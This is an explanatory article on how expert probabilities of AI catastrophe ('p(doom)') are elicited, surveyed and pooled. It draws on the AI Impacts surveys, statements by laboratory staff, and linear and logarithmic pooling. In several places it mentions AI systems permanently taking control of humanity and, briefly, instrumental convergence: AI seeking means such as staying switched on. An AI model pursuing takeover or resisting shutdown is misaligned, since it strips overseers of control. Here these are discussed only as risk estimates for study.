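# Expert estimates of AI risk: how they are collected and combined, and whether people neglect their peers' judgements

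## What is an expert asked when asked for the probability of an AI catastrophe?

Expert estimates of AI risk are the probabilities that AI researchers, forecasters and staff of AI companies give for a disaster caused by AI, most often human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. They come from surveys, forecasting tournaments, interviews and social media posts, and range from near zero to near certainty. Such an estimate is informally called p(doom), short for "probability of doom". L'Express' *La probabilité que l'IA détruise l'humanité*, citing the New York Times, traces the term to a Boston programmer in 2009 and credits the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky with spreading it.

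The term reached a much wider public in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend), replied that Coxon was right and put his own figure at ">10% within the next decade". *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported both posts. *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (PinkNews, 2026) reported that Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the UN on AI, suspected "PR and marketing". The dispute was largely over whether the researchers meant what they said, but it is also unclear exactly what Hubinger was claiming.

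Hubinger's post is more specific than most. It gives the probability that AI kills all humans within ten years, and it presents the figure as his own opinion. Financial Express' *AI could kill all humans* pointed out that Anthropic had assigned no such probability. But "more than 10%" is only a lower bound, so his estimate could be 11% or 80%. He called the risk from existing models low, so the estimate concerns systems that nobody has built yet. MyJoyOnline's reprint of a BBC report noted that he did not explain how they would kill everyone.

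Newspapers then altered the claim. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) moved the deadline to 2030 and credited a "whistleblower", and L’Express attributed the 10% to Coxon. Both seem to have combined Hubinger's percentage with Coxon's post. The change of date matters because a 10% risk spread evenly over ten years would be only about 4% by the middle of 2030.

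### Probability, odds and log odds

Hubinger's figure is a subjective probability, which is a number for how strongly a person expects something, given the evidence that person has. It isn't a frequency, like the accident rate of a group of drivers, because there are no past cases of extinction by AI to count. One standard way to define the number is by betting. Someone whose probability is 10% regards 10 pence as a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if the event happens. Two people with different evidence can hold different probabilities for the same event without either having made a mistake. *We're all going to die?*, a political scientist's essay on the affair, accepts the percentages as confidence levels and objects only when readers treat them like lottery odds.

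Much of the mathematics of combining opinions uses odds instead of probabilities. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, or p/(1 − p). A probability of 10% gives odds of 0.10/0.90, or one to nine. The log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so a probability of 10% has log odds of ln(1/9) ≈ −2.20. A probability of 50% has log odds of zero, and 90% has log odds of about +2.20.

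The log-odds scale is useful because evidence adds up on it. By Bayes' rule, a piece of evidence multiplies the odds of an event by how many times likelier the evidence is if the event will happen than if it won't. If someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 10% learns a fact that is three times as likely if catastrophe is coming, the odds go from 1:9 to 3:9, which is a probability of 25%. This adds 1.10 to the log odds, and it would add the same amount from any other starting point. The scale also spreads out small probabilities. Moving from 1% to 10% adds 2.40 to the log odds, while moving from 41% to 50%, also nine percentage points, adds 0.36.

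Some critics think that governments, at least, should disregard these estimates. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue this in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. An insurer derives a probability from a reference class, a set of similar past cases, and an astronomer can derive part of the risk of an asteroid strike from physics. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that extinction by AI has neither a reference class nor a theory, and that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification that a number alone cannot provide. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* more harshly likens the exchange of percentages to a late-night dormitory conversation.

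This is a good objection to treating 10% as a measurement, but 10% is still what Hubinger expects, and Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to forecasting AI risk as an academic activity. The philosopher Carissa Véliz goes further in The Irish Times, writing that predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless". This seems too quick, because a wide spread proves that most respondents are far from the truth, but their average may still carry information. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey by Grace and colleagues, acknowledges that AI researchers have no known skill at forecasting, but adds that averages of many noisy guesses have done fairly well in other fields.

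### The outcome, the date and the conditions

An expert asked for the probability of "doom" could be estimating any of several events. *Extinction of the human species*, a scholarly review, uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk as a threat of either premature extinction or permanent, drastic damage to what intelligent life from Earth could become. The second part of the definition includes futures where people survive under the permanent rule of AI systems. The review then uses "existential risk" interchangeably with extinction for its own purposes, and it finds no single precise definition of "global catastrophic risk". If specialists use these terms loosely, a researcher answering a journalist probably will too.

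Public estimates vary as a result. *The Problem* quotes two quite different figures from Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who helped to found modern AI, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* collects other estimates.

| Speaker | Figure | Outcome | Date | Reported in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | over 10% | AI kills all humans | within the next decade | VandeHei and Allen |
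| Samuel Marks (Anthropic) | none | extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" | possibly the next few years | VandeHei and Allen |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% | AI wipes out humanity | next 20 years | *The Problem* |
| Geoffrey Hinton | over 50% | "the existential threat" | none | *The Problem* |
| Elon Musk | up to 20% | "the risk" | none | Axios |
| Dario Amodei (head of Anthropic) | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none | Axios |

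Readers can't use these figures to rank people by how worried they are, because the figures cover different outcomes. Amodei's 25% covers anything he would count as really bad, while Hubinger's figure covers only the death of everyone, so Amodei may well think extinction is less likely than Hubinger does. Even one person can truthfully give different answers. Someone who sees a 20% chance of AI systems taking control for good, and expects humans to survive half of those takeovers, could report a p(doom) of 20% for takeover or 10% for extinction.

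Extinction is one form of existential catastrophe, so it cannot be more probable than existential catastrophe as a whole, and an event cannot be more likely by 2030 than by 2050. Survey answers do not always satisfy these constraints. Grace and colleagues asked each respondent one of three questions. The first was about the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second was about the probability that human inability to control advanced AI would cause this outcome. The third was the first question with a limit of 100 years.

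The second question drew higher answers than the first, with a median of 10% against 5% and a mean of 19.4% against 16.2%, even though it describes a narrower event and should have drawn lower ones. Different people answered the two questions, but with 1,321 and 661 respondents, chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap in the means. Perhaps the mention of lost control brought to mind a vivid path to catastrophe. The 100-year limit made little difference, with the median still at 5% and the mean at 14.4%.

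The form of the question can greatly change the answer. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* cites an experiment by Karger and colleagues (2023), in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI in two formats. Those who first saw example odds of rare events gave estimates nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those given in the other format. The effect may be weaker for AI researchers, who are more used to small numbers.

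The date in a question can change both the estimate and how much people appear to disagree. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project whose AI forecasters estimate the chance of losses of a definite size, up to the death of a tenth of the world's population. They put the chance that AI causes a loss that large below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, people sceptical of AI risk and people concerned about it differed by roughly 20 percentage points on existential catastrophe. When the question covered the next thousand years and a broader set of harms, including very low well-being, their medians were 30% and 40%. Part of their apparent disagreement about whether AI is dangerous was therefore about when harm would occur and which harms count.

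Speakers leave out a forecast's conditions more often than any other part of it. A forecast may allow for the laws and safeguards that people will probably adopt, or it may assume that nobody intervenes. Suppose someone expects a 40% chance of catastrophe if governments do nothing and 2.5% if they act well, and thinks it 80% likely that they will act well. Her overall probability is 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 2.5% = 10%. She could sincerely quote either 40% or 10% in an interview. A reader commenting on Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* pointed out that some low forecasts surely assume that governments will curb the technology, so those forecasts are no argument against curbing it.

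It is hard to say how much the conditions in a question change people's answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event. The survey adapted the first of Grace and colleagues' questions and added the word "unimpeded" in a parenthesis. The median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among the AI researchers. But the audience had chosen to attend an event about AI risk and picked from ranges instead of typing a number, so the added word may explain little of the difference.

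### Why nobody can score a forecast of extinction

In most fields, a careless forecast eventually counts against the forecaster. Harford recounts how Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies expert prediction, tied forecasts to an objective measure and a deadline, then waited for the outcomes. A scoring rule gives a forecast a mark based on the stated probability and the outcome. The rule is *proper* if forecasters get their best expected mark by stating the probability they really believe.

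The best-known example is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. Suppose a forecaster believes that a certain bank has a 10% chance of failing this year. If she says 10%, she expects a score of 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09. If she exaggerates and says 30%, she expects 0.13. If she rounds down to zero, she expects 0.10. For a belief p and a statement q, the expected score is

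p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

Her answer does not affect the first term on the right. The second term is the penalty for misstatement, and it is zero only when q equals p.

When the forecast is about human extinction rather than the bank, nobody will be left to work out or receive the score if the event happens. The term p(1 − q)² drops out of the forecaster's expected score, leaving (1 − p)q², which is smallest at q = 0. So a forecaster who wants the best score should report zero, whether she thinks the probability is 1% or 90%. Waiting longer does not help, because people can score an extinction forecast only if extinction has not happened.

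Humanity's survival would also be only weak evidence about whose estimate was better. If humanity still exists in September 2036, someone who gave a 1% probability of extinction by then will have a better Brier score than someone who gave 10%. But the first person gave survival a probability of 0.99 and the second gave it 0.90, so the evidence favours the first by a factor of only 1.1.

When experts face no penalty for error, other motives can influence their estimates more. Harford lists attention and reputation among the reasons people make predictions, and Hall similarly suspects marketing. Experts can also be under pressure to understate their fears. Coxon claimed that executives and senior researchers tone down their language for the press and express more fear in private. Outsiders have no good way to tell which pressure is stronger in a given case.

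Forecasts of smaller disasters can be checked, since people will be around to record whether AI causes a thousand deaths or a billion pounds of damage. A good record on those forecasts is some evidence of skill at forecasting extinction, to the extent that small and large disasters share causes, which is disputed. Researchers have also devised ways to reward people based on how their answers compare with other people's, without having to know the outcome.

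### Whose opinion is in the number?

Even a precise and sincere estimate may not show whether the expert has allowed for other people's views. An *independent impression* is what a person would estimate from the evidence alone, before allowing for what others think. The same person may have a second estimate, also legitimate, which she would act on and which takes into account that other informed people disagree with her. Hinton's two figures might be an example. The higher may be his independent impression and the lower what remains after he allows for less worried colleagues. But the figures may instead refer to different outcomes, and we can't tell which from the two quotations alone.

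The difference matters when someone combines the estimates. Suppose an engineer's tests give her an impression of 40%, and two colleagues each have an impression of 10% from their own, separate evidence. The average of the three impressions is 20%. If the colleagues hear the engineer's figure before a pollster arrives, and each moves halfway towards it, the pollster collects 40%, 25% and 25%, and reports an average of 30%. The engineer's impression now carries two thirds of the weight instead of one third, because it determines all of her own answer and half of each colleague's.

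If the engineer's tests were good, her colleagues probably made their estimates more accurate by moving towards hers. But it is a mistake to treat the three answers as separate readings of the evidence. If all three people had moved to the common average, the pollster would have got 20% after all, but would also have seen a unanimity that they had not reached independently. Interviewers could avoid this problem by asking each person for both numbers, but they rarely do. Even independent impressions may not rest on independent evidence, since people who have read the same papers will lean the same way without talking to each other.

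This makes the statements of September 2026 hard to interpret. Hubinger wrote that "we" believe AI could kill everyone, and Marks described what "AI developers" believe and added that senior employees worry more. Both work at the same company and were partly reporting their colleagues' beliefs. Hubinger may have based his 10% on results he has examined himself, or he may have been influenced by years of conversation with people who say 10% or 20%. A reader comparing his figure with Amodei's cannot tell how much one influenced the other.

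Better questions would remove some of this confusion, but two problems would remain. First, even if every expert gave an independent impression of the same outcome by the same date, somebody would still have to combine answers of 0.1%, 10% and 90%, and averaging the probabilities gives a very different result from averaging the log odds. Second, the experts may not have taken account of what their peers know. A researcher inside a laboratory has seen results that an outside forecaster has not, and the forecaster may know far more about how often confident predictions of upheaval fail. If each has given the other's knowledge due weight, the remaining gap between their estimates reflects a real difference in judgement. If not, some of the gap exists because one of them has evidence that the other has not yet used.

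## What have experts and laboratory staff answered?

The largest set of answers comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Katja Grace led all four rounds and kept almost all of the questions the same to make the answers comparable over time. For the 2023 round, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the group wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone it could find an address for who had recently published at five large AI conferences or in one leading journal. 2,778 people replied, a response rate the group puts at 15%.

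The three versions of the extinction question described earlier had medians of 5% or 10%. AI Impacts also asked all respondents about the chance of "extremely bad outcomes (e.g. human extinction)", and the median was 5%, the same as in 2016.

The next round took place in December 2024, but AI Impacts published it only in September 2026, the month Coxon resigned. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), in the Hungarian business press, gives the main results. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. On the general version of the question, the median was 10% and the mean 18.3%. Across all three versions, the mean was 18.2% among 1,489 people. Of these, 51% put the probability at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

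### Did researchers become twice as worried?

The median on the general question doubled between the two rounds, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few more respondents choose the higher number. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents in 2023 gave at least 10%, depending on the question. In 2024 the share was 51%. With 1,489 respondents, sampling error alone is about 2.5 percentage points either way, and the median would have been below 10% if slightly fewer people had chosen 10% or more. Researchers probably became somewhat more worried, but the change was much smaller than a doubling.

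The mean has a different weakness, which is that at least half of it comes from the most worried quarter of respondents. Hanania gives the quartiles of the 2024 answers as 1%, 10% and 25%, so a quarter of respondents answered 1% or less and another quarter answered 25% or more. Even if everyone in the lower three quarters had answered at the top of their range, they would have contributed only 9 points to the mean of 18.2%. The most worried quarter must have contributed the rest, with an average answer of about 37% or higher.

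Newspapers simplified the 2023 survey result. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the headlines of January 2024 were all variations on the claim that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. But the question also covers permanent disempowerment, and AI Impacts says it cannot tell how much of the probability respondents meant for literal extinction. It sees some evidence that the fraction is low, because several respondents wrote about other disasters in their comments.

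It is also unclear how far respondents would act on their estimates. Asked in 2024 which speed of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose faster, 34% slower and 29% the current speed. Someone can, without contradiction, give catastrophe a 10% chance and still want faster progress, if they expect enormous benefits or think that speed does not affect the risk. Nor does a probability of 5% or 10% identify someone as a pessimist about AI. In 2023, 68.3% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

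### What the researchers got wrong about speed

AI Impacts published the December 2024 answers 21 months later, so they don't reflect anything that happened in AI in 2025 or 2026. The delay would matter less if researchers had anticipated those developments, but the earlier rounds give little reason to think they did.

In 2022 the researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. A year later the date was 2047, and in December 2024 it was 2042. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* also asked about particular tasks, and the combined forecast in 2023 was that AI would need 22 years to prove theorems good enough for the top mathematics journals and 27 years to solve famous open problems. By September 2026 people were already using AI to answer mathematical questions that had been open for decades,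 according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Even if mathematicians still did part of that work, the forecast looks too slow by many years.

Researchers who underestimated the speed of AI progress could have put the risk too high or too low. Faster progress leaves less time for safety research, but watching systems improve quickly without disaster may make a researcher less worried. The 10% median comes from a group of researchers in late 2024 who may well have expected slower progress than followed, and they might answer differently today.

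### Would the people who stayed silent have answered differently?

Nine in ten of the researchers whom AI Impacts invited in 2024 did not reply. If worried researchers were more willing to answer than others, the results overstate the concern in the field. Those who put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more made up 51% of respondents. If they were twice as likely to reply as the rest, they would still make up about 34% of the field, but the field's median estimate would be below 10%.

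AI Impacts argues that the bias is smaller than this. Its invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. About 15% of the people who looked at the questions answered none, and many of them probably left before the page that mentions extinction. In 2023, 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end. Even if the least worried 5% had dropped out, and the least worried 5% of the rest had skipped the extinction question, the median would still have been 5%.

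The most persuasive check is AI Impacts' question about how much thought respondents had given to the social effects of machines smarter than humans. Only 10.3% called it a particular interest. People who had thought about it "a little" or "very little" gave the same 5% median as everyone else, and they are unlikely to have taken the survey to raise the alarm.

These checks seem enough to reject the idea that committed campaigners produced the median, but campaigners could still have raised the mean. If the 10.3% with a particular interest gave 50% on average, which is only a guess, the 2023 mean would fall from 16.2% to about 12% without them. The checks also don't show that researchers who ignored the invitation would have agreed with the equally uninterested ones who accepted it, and they are for 2023, before the response rate fell by a third.

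Some differences in response rates pushed the results the other way. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to reply, and those who did gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment. Women were also less likely to reply and expected less extreme outcomes, but they made up only about a tenth of the people invited.

Even if everyone invited to a survey responded, the results would still depend on who was invited. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about the field's potential, since pessimists are less likely to make a career in it. It is hard to guess whether this would raise or lower estimates of risk, because people who are optimistic about AI's potential may expect it to be beneficial, but they may also expect it to become very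 powerful and fear it more as a result.

### Does 5% mean 5%?

In the experiment by Karger and colleagues mentioned in the previous section, a different question format lowered estimates of extinction risk by nearly six orders of magnitude. Respondents given that format first read examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave their own estimate in the form "1 in X". The experiment was part of the researchers' work on a forecasting tournament in which experts and superforecasters tried to persuade one another.

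This changed two things at once. The lightning figure may have worked as an anchor, a number that pulls later estimates towards it. The "1 in X" format may also have helped people express very small probabilities, since someone who thinks in whole percentages cannot give an answer between 0% and 1%. We cannot tell from the experiment which of these lowered the answers, or which group's answers were closer to what people really believe.

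AI Impacts thinks its respondents meant what they wrote. Someone who believed the risk was one in a million but felt obliged to enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1%. It is hard to see why they would choose 5%, and harder still to see why many chose 10%, 25% or more. AI Impacts also points out that respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or slightly higher numbers, though more thought should have corrected an error caused by the answer format.

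The first argument is good. The last one is weaker, because people who decide a risk is negligible usually stop thinking about it, so those who continue are likely to be worried. The format probably matters most at the bottom of the range, where an answer of 1% could stand for anything from 1% down to one in a million. This hardly affects the median or the mean, but it could greatly affect a method that averages log odds, because 1% is further from one in a million than from 98% on that scale.

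Multiple-choice ranges introduce another error. In the Harvard survey described earlier, people picked a range, and the researchers averaged the midpoints. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a mean of 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. If every range was 20 points wide, like the one from 40% to 60%, using midpoints could have moved the mean by at most 10 points. The rest of the gap must have other causes, such as who chose to attend.

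Some surveys don't ask for numerical estimates. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers how plausible it was that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30.4% found this very plausible and 33.3% somewhat plausible, while 7.8% found it not plausible at all. No one can convert these answers into a p(doom), because a "major risk" may be a small chance of something terrible. A respondent who believes there is a 2% chance of extinction could honestly answer "very plausible".

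The definition of a catastrophe can have a similar effect. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 18 of 24 risks more than 10% likely to turn catastrophic within five years, but a financial loss of $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic.

People's answers also depend on whether the question mentions existential risk. Portfolio cites a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named it as their main concern in response to an open-ended question. This is apparently the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, which AI Impacts criticises for its 4% response rate. The result is compatible with a median of 10%, because a researcher can think extinction fairly possible and still worry more about things she expects to happen soon. In the 2024 round of AI Impacts' own survey, 83% thought AI's role in spreading false information deserved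 substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

Small changes of wording can affect the answers even to questions that sound simple. In 2024 the researchers expected machines to have an even chance of doing every *task* by 2042, but of being able to take over every *occupation* only by 2098. Occupations consist of tasks, so the dates should be close. In 2023 the answers also depended on whether AI Impacts fixed the year and asked for a probability, or fixed the probability and asked for a year. The first method gave 34 years until an even chance of machines doing every task, and the second gave 17. The extinction medians look more stable, at 5% or 10% in every version of the question, but every version asked for a percentage, so their agreement doesn't resolve the problem that Karger and colleagues found.

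### Why do people in AI safety give higher numbers?

In February 2026, attendees of that year's Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leading figures in AI safety and the study of existential risk, answered a survey about the future before the event. Among the 59 who agreed to make their answers public, the median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%.

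| Who answered | Answers | Response rate | Outcome and date | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI authors, 2023 | 1,321 | 15% for the whole survey | extinction or similar disempowerment from AI, no date | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI authors, 2023 | 661 | 15% for the whole survey | the same, from loss of control | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI authors, December 2024 | not known for this version (1,489 over all three) | 10% for the whole survey | extinction or similar disempowerment from AI, no date | 10% | 18.3% |
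| Summit attendees, February 2026 | 59 | not known | extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 34% |

The attendees' question had a deadline, which should have made their answers lower than those of the AI authors. But it does not seem to have been limited to disasters caused by AI, so some of the 25% may reflect the risk of pandemics or nuclear war. The attendees also answered 14 months later, after a period of rapid progress. These differences probably do not explain the whole gap, because the two groups consist of very different people.

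One explanation is self-selection, since people who think AI is dangerous are more likely to work on making it safe. Suppose that a fifth of all AI researchers put the risk at 50% and the rest put it at 5%. The median for the field is then 5% and the mean 14%. If the worried fifth are ten times as likely to go into safety work, they will make up 71% of safety researchers. A survey of safety researchers would find a median of 50% and a mean of 37%, even though nobody had changed their estimate.

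The other explanation is that people who study the problem full-time learn something that ought to worry everyone. A single survey can't separate the two explanations, because under either one we would expect safety researchers to give higher numbers. Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts has the same difficulty. It found that the least worried experts were also the least familiar with the main ideas and arguments of AI safety. Only 21% of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. Respondents fell into two groups, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and one that saw it as an agent they might not be able to control. The first group may be less worried partly because they don't know the arguments, but people who already see AI as a tool also have little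 reason to read about instrumental convergence.

To tell learning from selection, researchers would have to question the same people before and after they studied the arguments, and preferably choose at random who studies them. In the AI Impacts data, ordinary AI researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave only slightly higher answers than those who had not. If thinking about AI risk were enough to persuade people, the difference should have been larger. This is weak evidence for selection, unless only specialists get to know the persuasive arguments.

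Anonymity does not seem to be the main reason for the high numbers, although it might make people more willing to admit fear. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, an earlier survey of people working on AI risk, pointed out that three previous anonymous surveys had produced clearly lower estimates. The choice of respondents probably mattered more than anonymity.

### A panel that answers repeatedly

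The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which questions the same experts repeatedly. This should eventually show whether individuals change their minds, which the AI Impacts surveys cannot show because they use new respondents in each round. Many of LEAP's questions are about the speed and effects of AI and bear only indirectly on catastrophe. According to Portfolio, the median expert on the panel expects much less progress than the heads of the leading laboratories do. Someone who expects slow progress will usually give a low probability of disaster in the next few years, even if she thinks very advanced systems would be dangerous.

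The panel also disagrees about questions unrelated to extinction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites the panel's forecasts of whether AI will solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of mathematics problems, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at about 81% or higher, and another quarter at about 30% or lower. Some of the disagreement about p(doom) may therefore be disagreement about what AI will be able to do.

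For LEAP, the institute described several ways AI might develop by 2030, including a "rapid" scenario. It asked the experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that this scenario was the closest match, and the average answer was 23%. The institute's report first presented such answers as probabilities, although the experts had not given any. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute changed the wording after readers objected.

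The readers were right to object, because experts with very different beliefs could give the same answer. One expert might think there is a 23% chance of progress so rapid that the whole panel will recognise it, and that otherwise nobody will call it rapid. Another might be certain that progress will be moderate, but expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid anyway. Both would answer 23%, although the second gives rapid progress no chance.

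### Laboratory staff

Nobody appears to have published a representative survey of what staff at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind think about the probability of catastrophe. The closest substitute is the 2023 AI Impacts survey, in which the median answer was at least 5% among respondents in industry and in academia alike. But industry includes far more than the leading laboratories, and Portfolio notes that those laboratories' staff are probably underrepresented in the 2024 round, because the companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds people to survey.

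Instead, the public has statements from people who chose to speak. Besides Hubinger's figure of more than 10% within a decade, *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown, so his overall estimate may be lower.

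Irving's estimate comes from a series of filmed interviews by Palisade Research, a non-profit that warns about AI's dangers. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade recorded 22 interviews with current and former laboratory staff and had published 12. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave a probability of at least 10%, and called that absurdly high. Only one of the 12 interviewees, Jeffrey Ladish, had worked at Anthropic.

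Palisade says that its sample is not representative. It approached people through its own contacts, those who agreed mostly had something to say, and members of safety teams are overrepresented. The interviews help explain why particular researchers are worried, but the proportion who are worried is almost no guide to their colleagues' views. In a laboratory with 2,000 employees, 100 could put the risk at 50% or more while the other 1,900 put it below 1%, and those 100 could account for every interview and news report. An employee who thinks the risk is 0.1% has little reason to announce it, and few journalists would report it if she did.

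Nanda said he would leave Google DeepMind if he did not believe his work there directly reduced the risks, which suggests another kind of selection. People who think the danger is negligible are unlikely to join a safety team, and those who think the work is futile are likely to leave, so the people who remain will tend to believe that the risk is serious and that they can help reduce it.

Staff also make claims about their colleagues' beliefs, and these claims are not very consistent. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds* quotes Coxon as saying that many at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". If he is right, many of the people building AI do not share the fear of extinction that he attributes to them. Marks, who wrote that senior employees worry more, is better placed to know than an outsider, but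 he works on safety, and people talk most to colleagues who share their interests.

Ghaffary, in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*, reports that more than 1,000 employees of the major AI companies signed a petition in July 2026 calling for some way of slowing AI development. More than a handful of staff are therefore concerned, but we can't infer from the petition how likely they think extinction is. People can want a slowdown because of cyberattacks or unemployment without expecting extinction.

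Ghaffary also reports the suspicion that such statements are marketing. This is more plausible for executives than for employees who resign or criticise their employer's plans, but outsiders cannot rule it out for either group. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told her interviewer that viewers should be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her salary.

A laboratory could find out what its staff think by sending the AI Impacts question to every employee, having an outside organisation guarantee anonymity, and publishing the response rate with the answers. If it also recorded each person's team and seniority, it could check whether Marks is right about senior staff and whether employees outside the safety teams are also worried.

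## How are many probabilities combined into one?

A survey of laboratory staff produces a list of probabilities, and pooling combines them into one figure with a formula. The usual formulas tend to agree to within about three percentage points when all the answers lie between 10% and 90%, but the choice of formula matters a lot for AI risk because many of the answers are close to zero.

Five experts might put the probability of the same catastrophe by the same date at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%. The pooled figure can be below 1% or above 15%, depending on the formula and on what the analyst assumes about the experts' evidence.

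### The median and the linear pool

The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted by size, which here is 5%. Its main attraction is that one respondent can't move it far. If the most worried expert raised her answer from 50% to 99%, the median would still be 5%. This is useful if some respondents have misread the question or are joking. But *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* (Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2021) points out that it is an advantage only if the outlying answers are wrong. If the expert who said 50% is the only one who has seen some alarming test results, the median discards most of what she knows.

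The linear pool is the arithmetic mean of the probabilities, with weights if the analyst trusts some experts more than others:

P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ, where the weights add up to 1.

With equal weights, the five estimates average 13.2%. The expert who said 50% contributes 10 of those percentage points, and the other four together contribute 3.2.

The argument for the linear pool is strongest when one of the experts has the right probability and nobody knows which. If each of the five is equally likely to be right, the chance of catastrophe is a fifth of 0.1%, plus a fifth of 1%, and so on, which comes to 13.2%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers someone who hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another and has no idea which to trust, and argues for using the mean, 5.5%.

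The linear pool also keeps the parts of a forecast consistent with the whole. Suppose one expert gives extinction a 1% chance and permanent disempowerment without extinction 9%, while another gives extinction 9% and disempowerment 1%. Both give a 10% chance of catastrophe overall. The linear pool gives 5% for each part and 10% for the whole. Averaging the log odds instead gives about 3.1% for each part but still 10% for the whole, so the parts no longer add up to the whole.

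### The logarithmic pool

To get the logarithmic pool, the analyst converts each probability to log odds, averages those, and converts the result back:

L = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + wₙLₙ, where L₁ to Lₙ are the experts' log odds, and P = eᴸ/(1 + eᴸ).

The five experts' log odds are −6.91, −4.60, −2.94, −2.20 and 0. Their average is −3.33, which corresponds to odds of about 1 to 28 and a probability of 3.5%. Multiplying the five odds together and taking the fifth root gives the same odds, so many writers call this method the geometric mean of odds.

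The logarithmic pool is much more sensitive than the linear pool to differences between small probabilities. If the least worried expert had said one in a million instead of 0.1%, the linear pool would still be 13.2%, but the logarithmic pool would fall from 3.5% to 0.9%. This sensitivity is good only if she had a reason for choosing the lower number. An engineer who has tested a component may be able to tell a risk of one in a thousand from one in a million. Probably no one can do this for AI catastrophe.

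An answer of exactly zero is worse, because it makes the pooled estimate zero whatever the other experts say. Analysts usually avoid this by replacing zeros with a small positive number, but the result can then depend heavily on the number chosen. In the example, replacing a zero with 0.01% would give a pooled estimate of 2.2%, and replacing it with 0.0001% would give 0.9%. Applying the logarithmic pool to a large survey of AI researchers would require this choice for every respondent who answered 0%.

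The main theoretical argument for the logarithmic pool is that it gives the same answer whether one updates on new evidence before or after pooling, a property called external Bayesianity. Suppose that all five experts learn a new fact and agree that it is three times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it is not. Each expert's odds triple, and so do the pooled odds, from 1:28 to about 3:28, or 9.7%. With the linear pool, updating the pooled 13.2% gives 31.4%, but pooling the experts' updated answers gives 23.4%.

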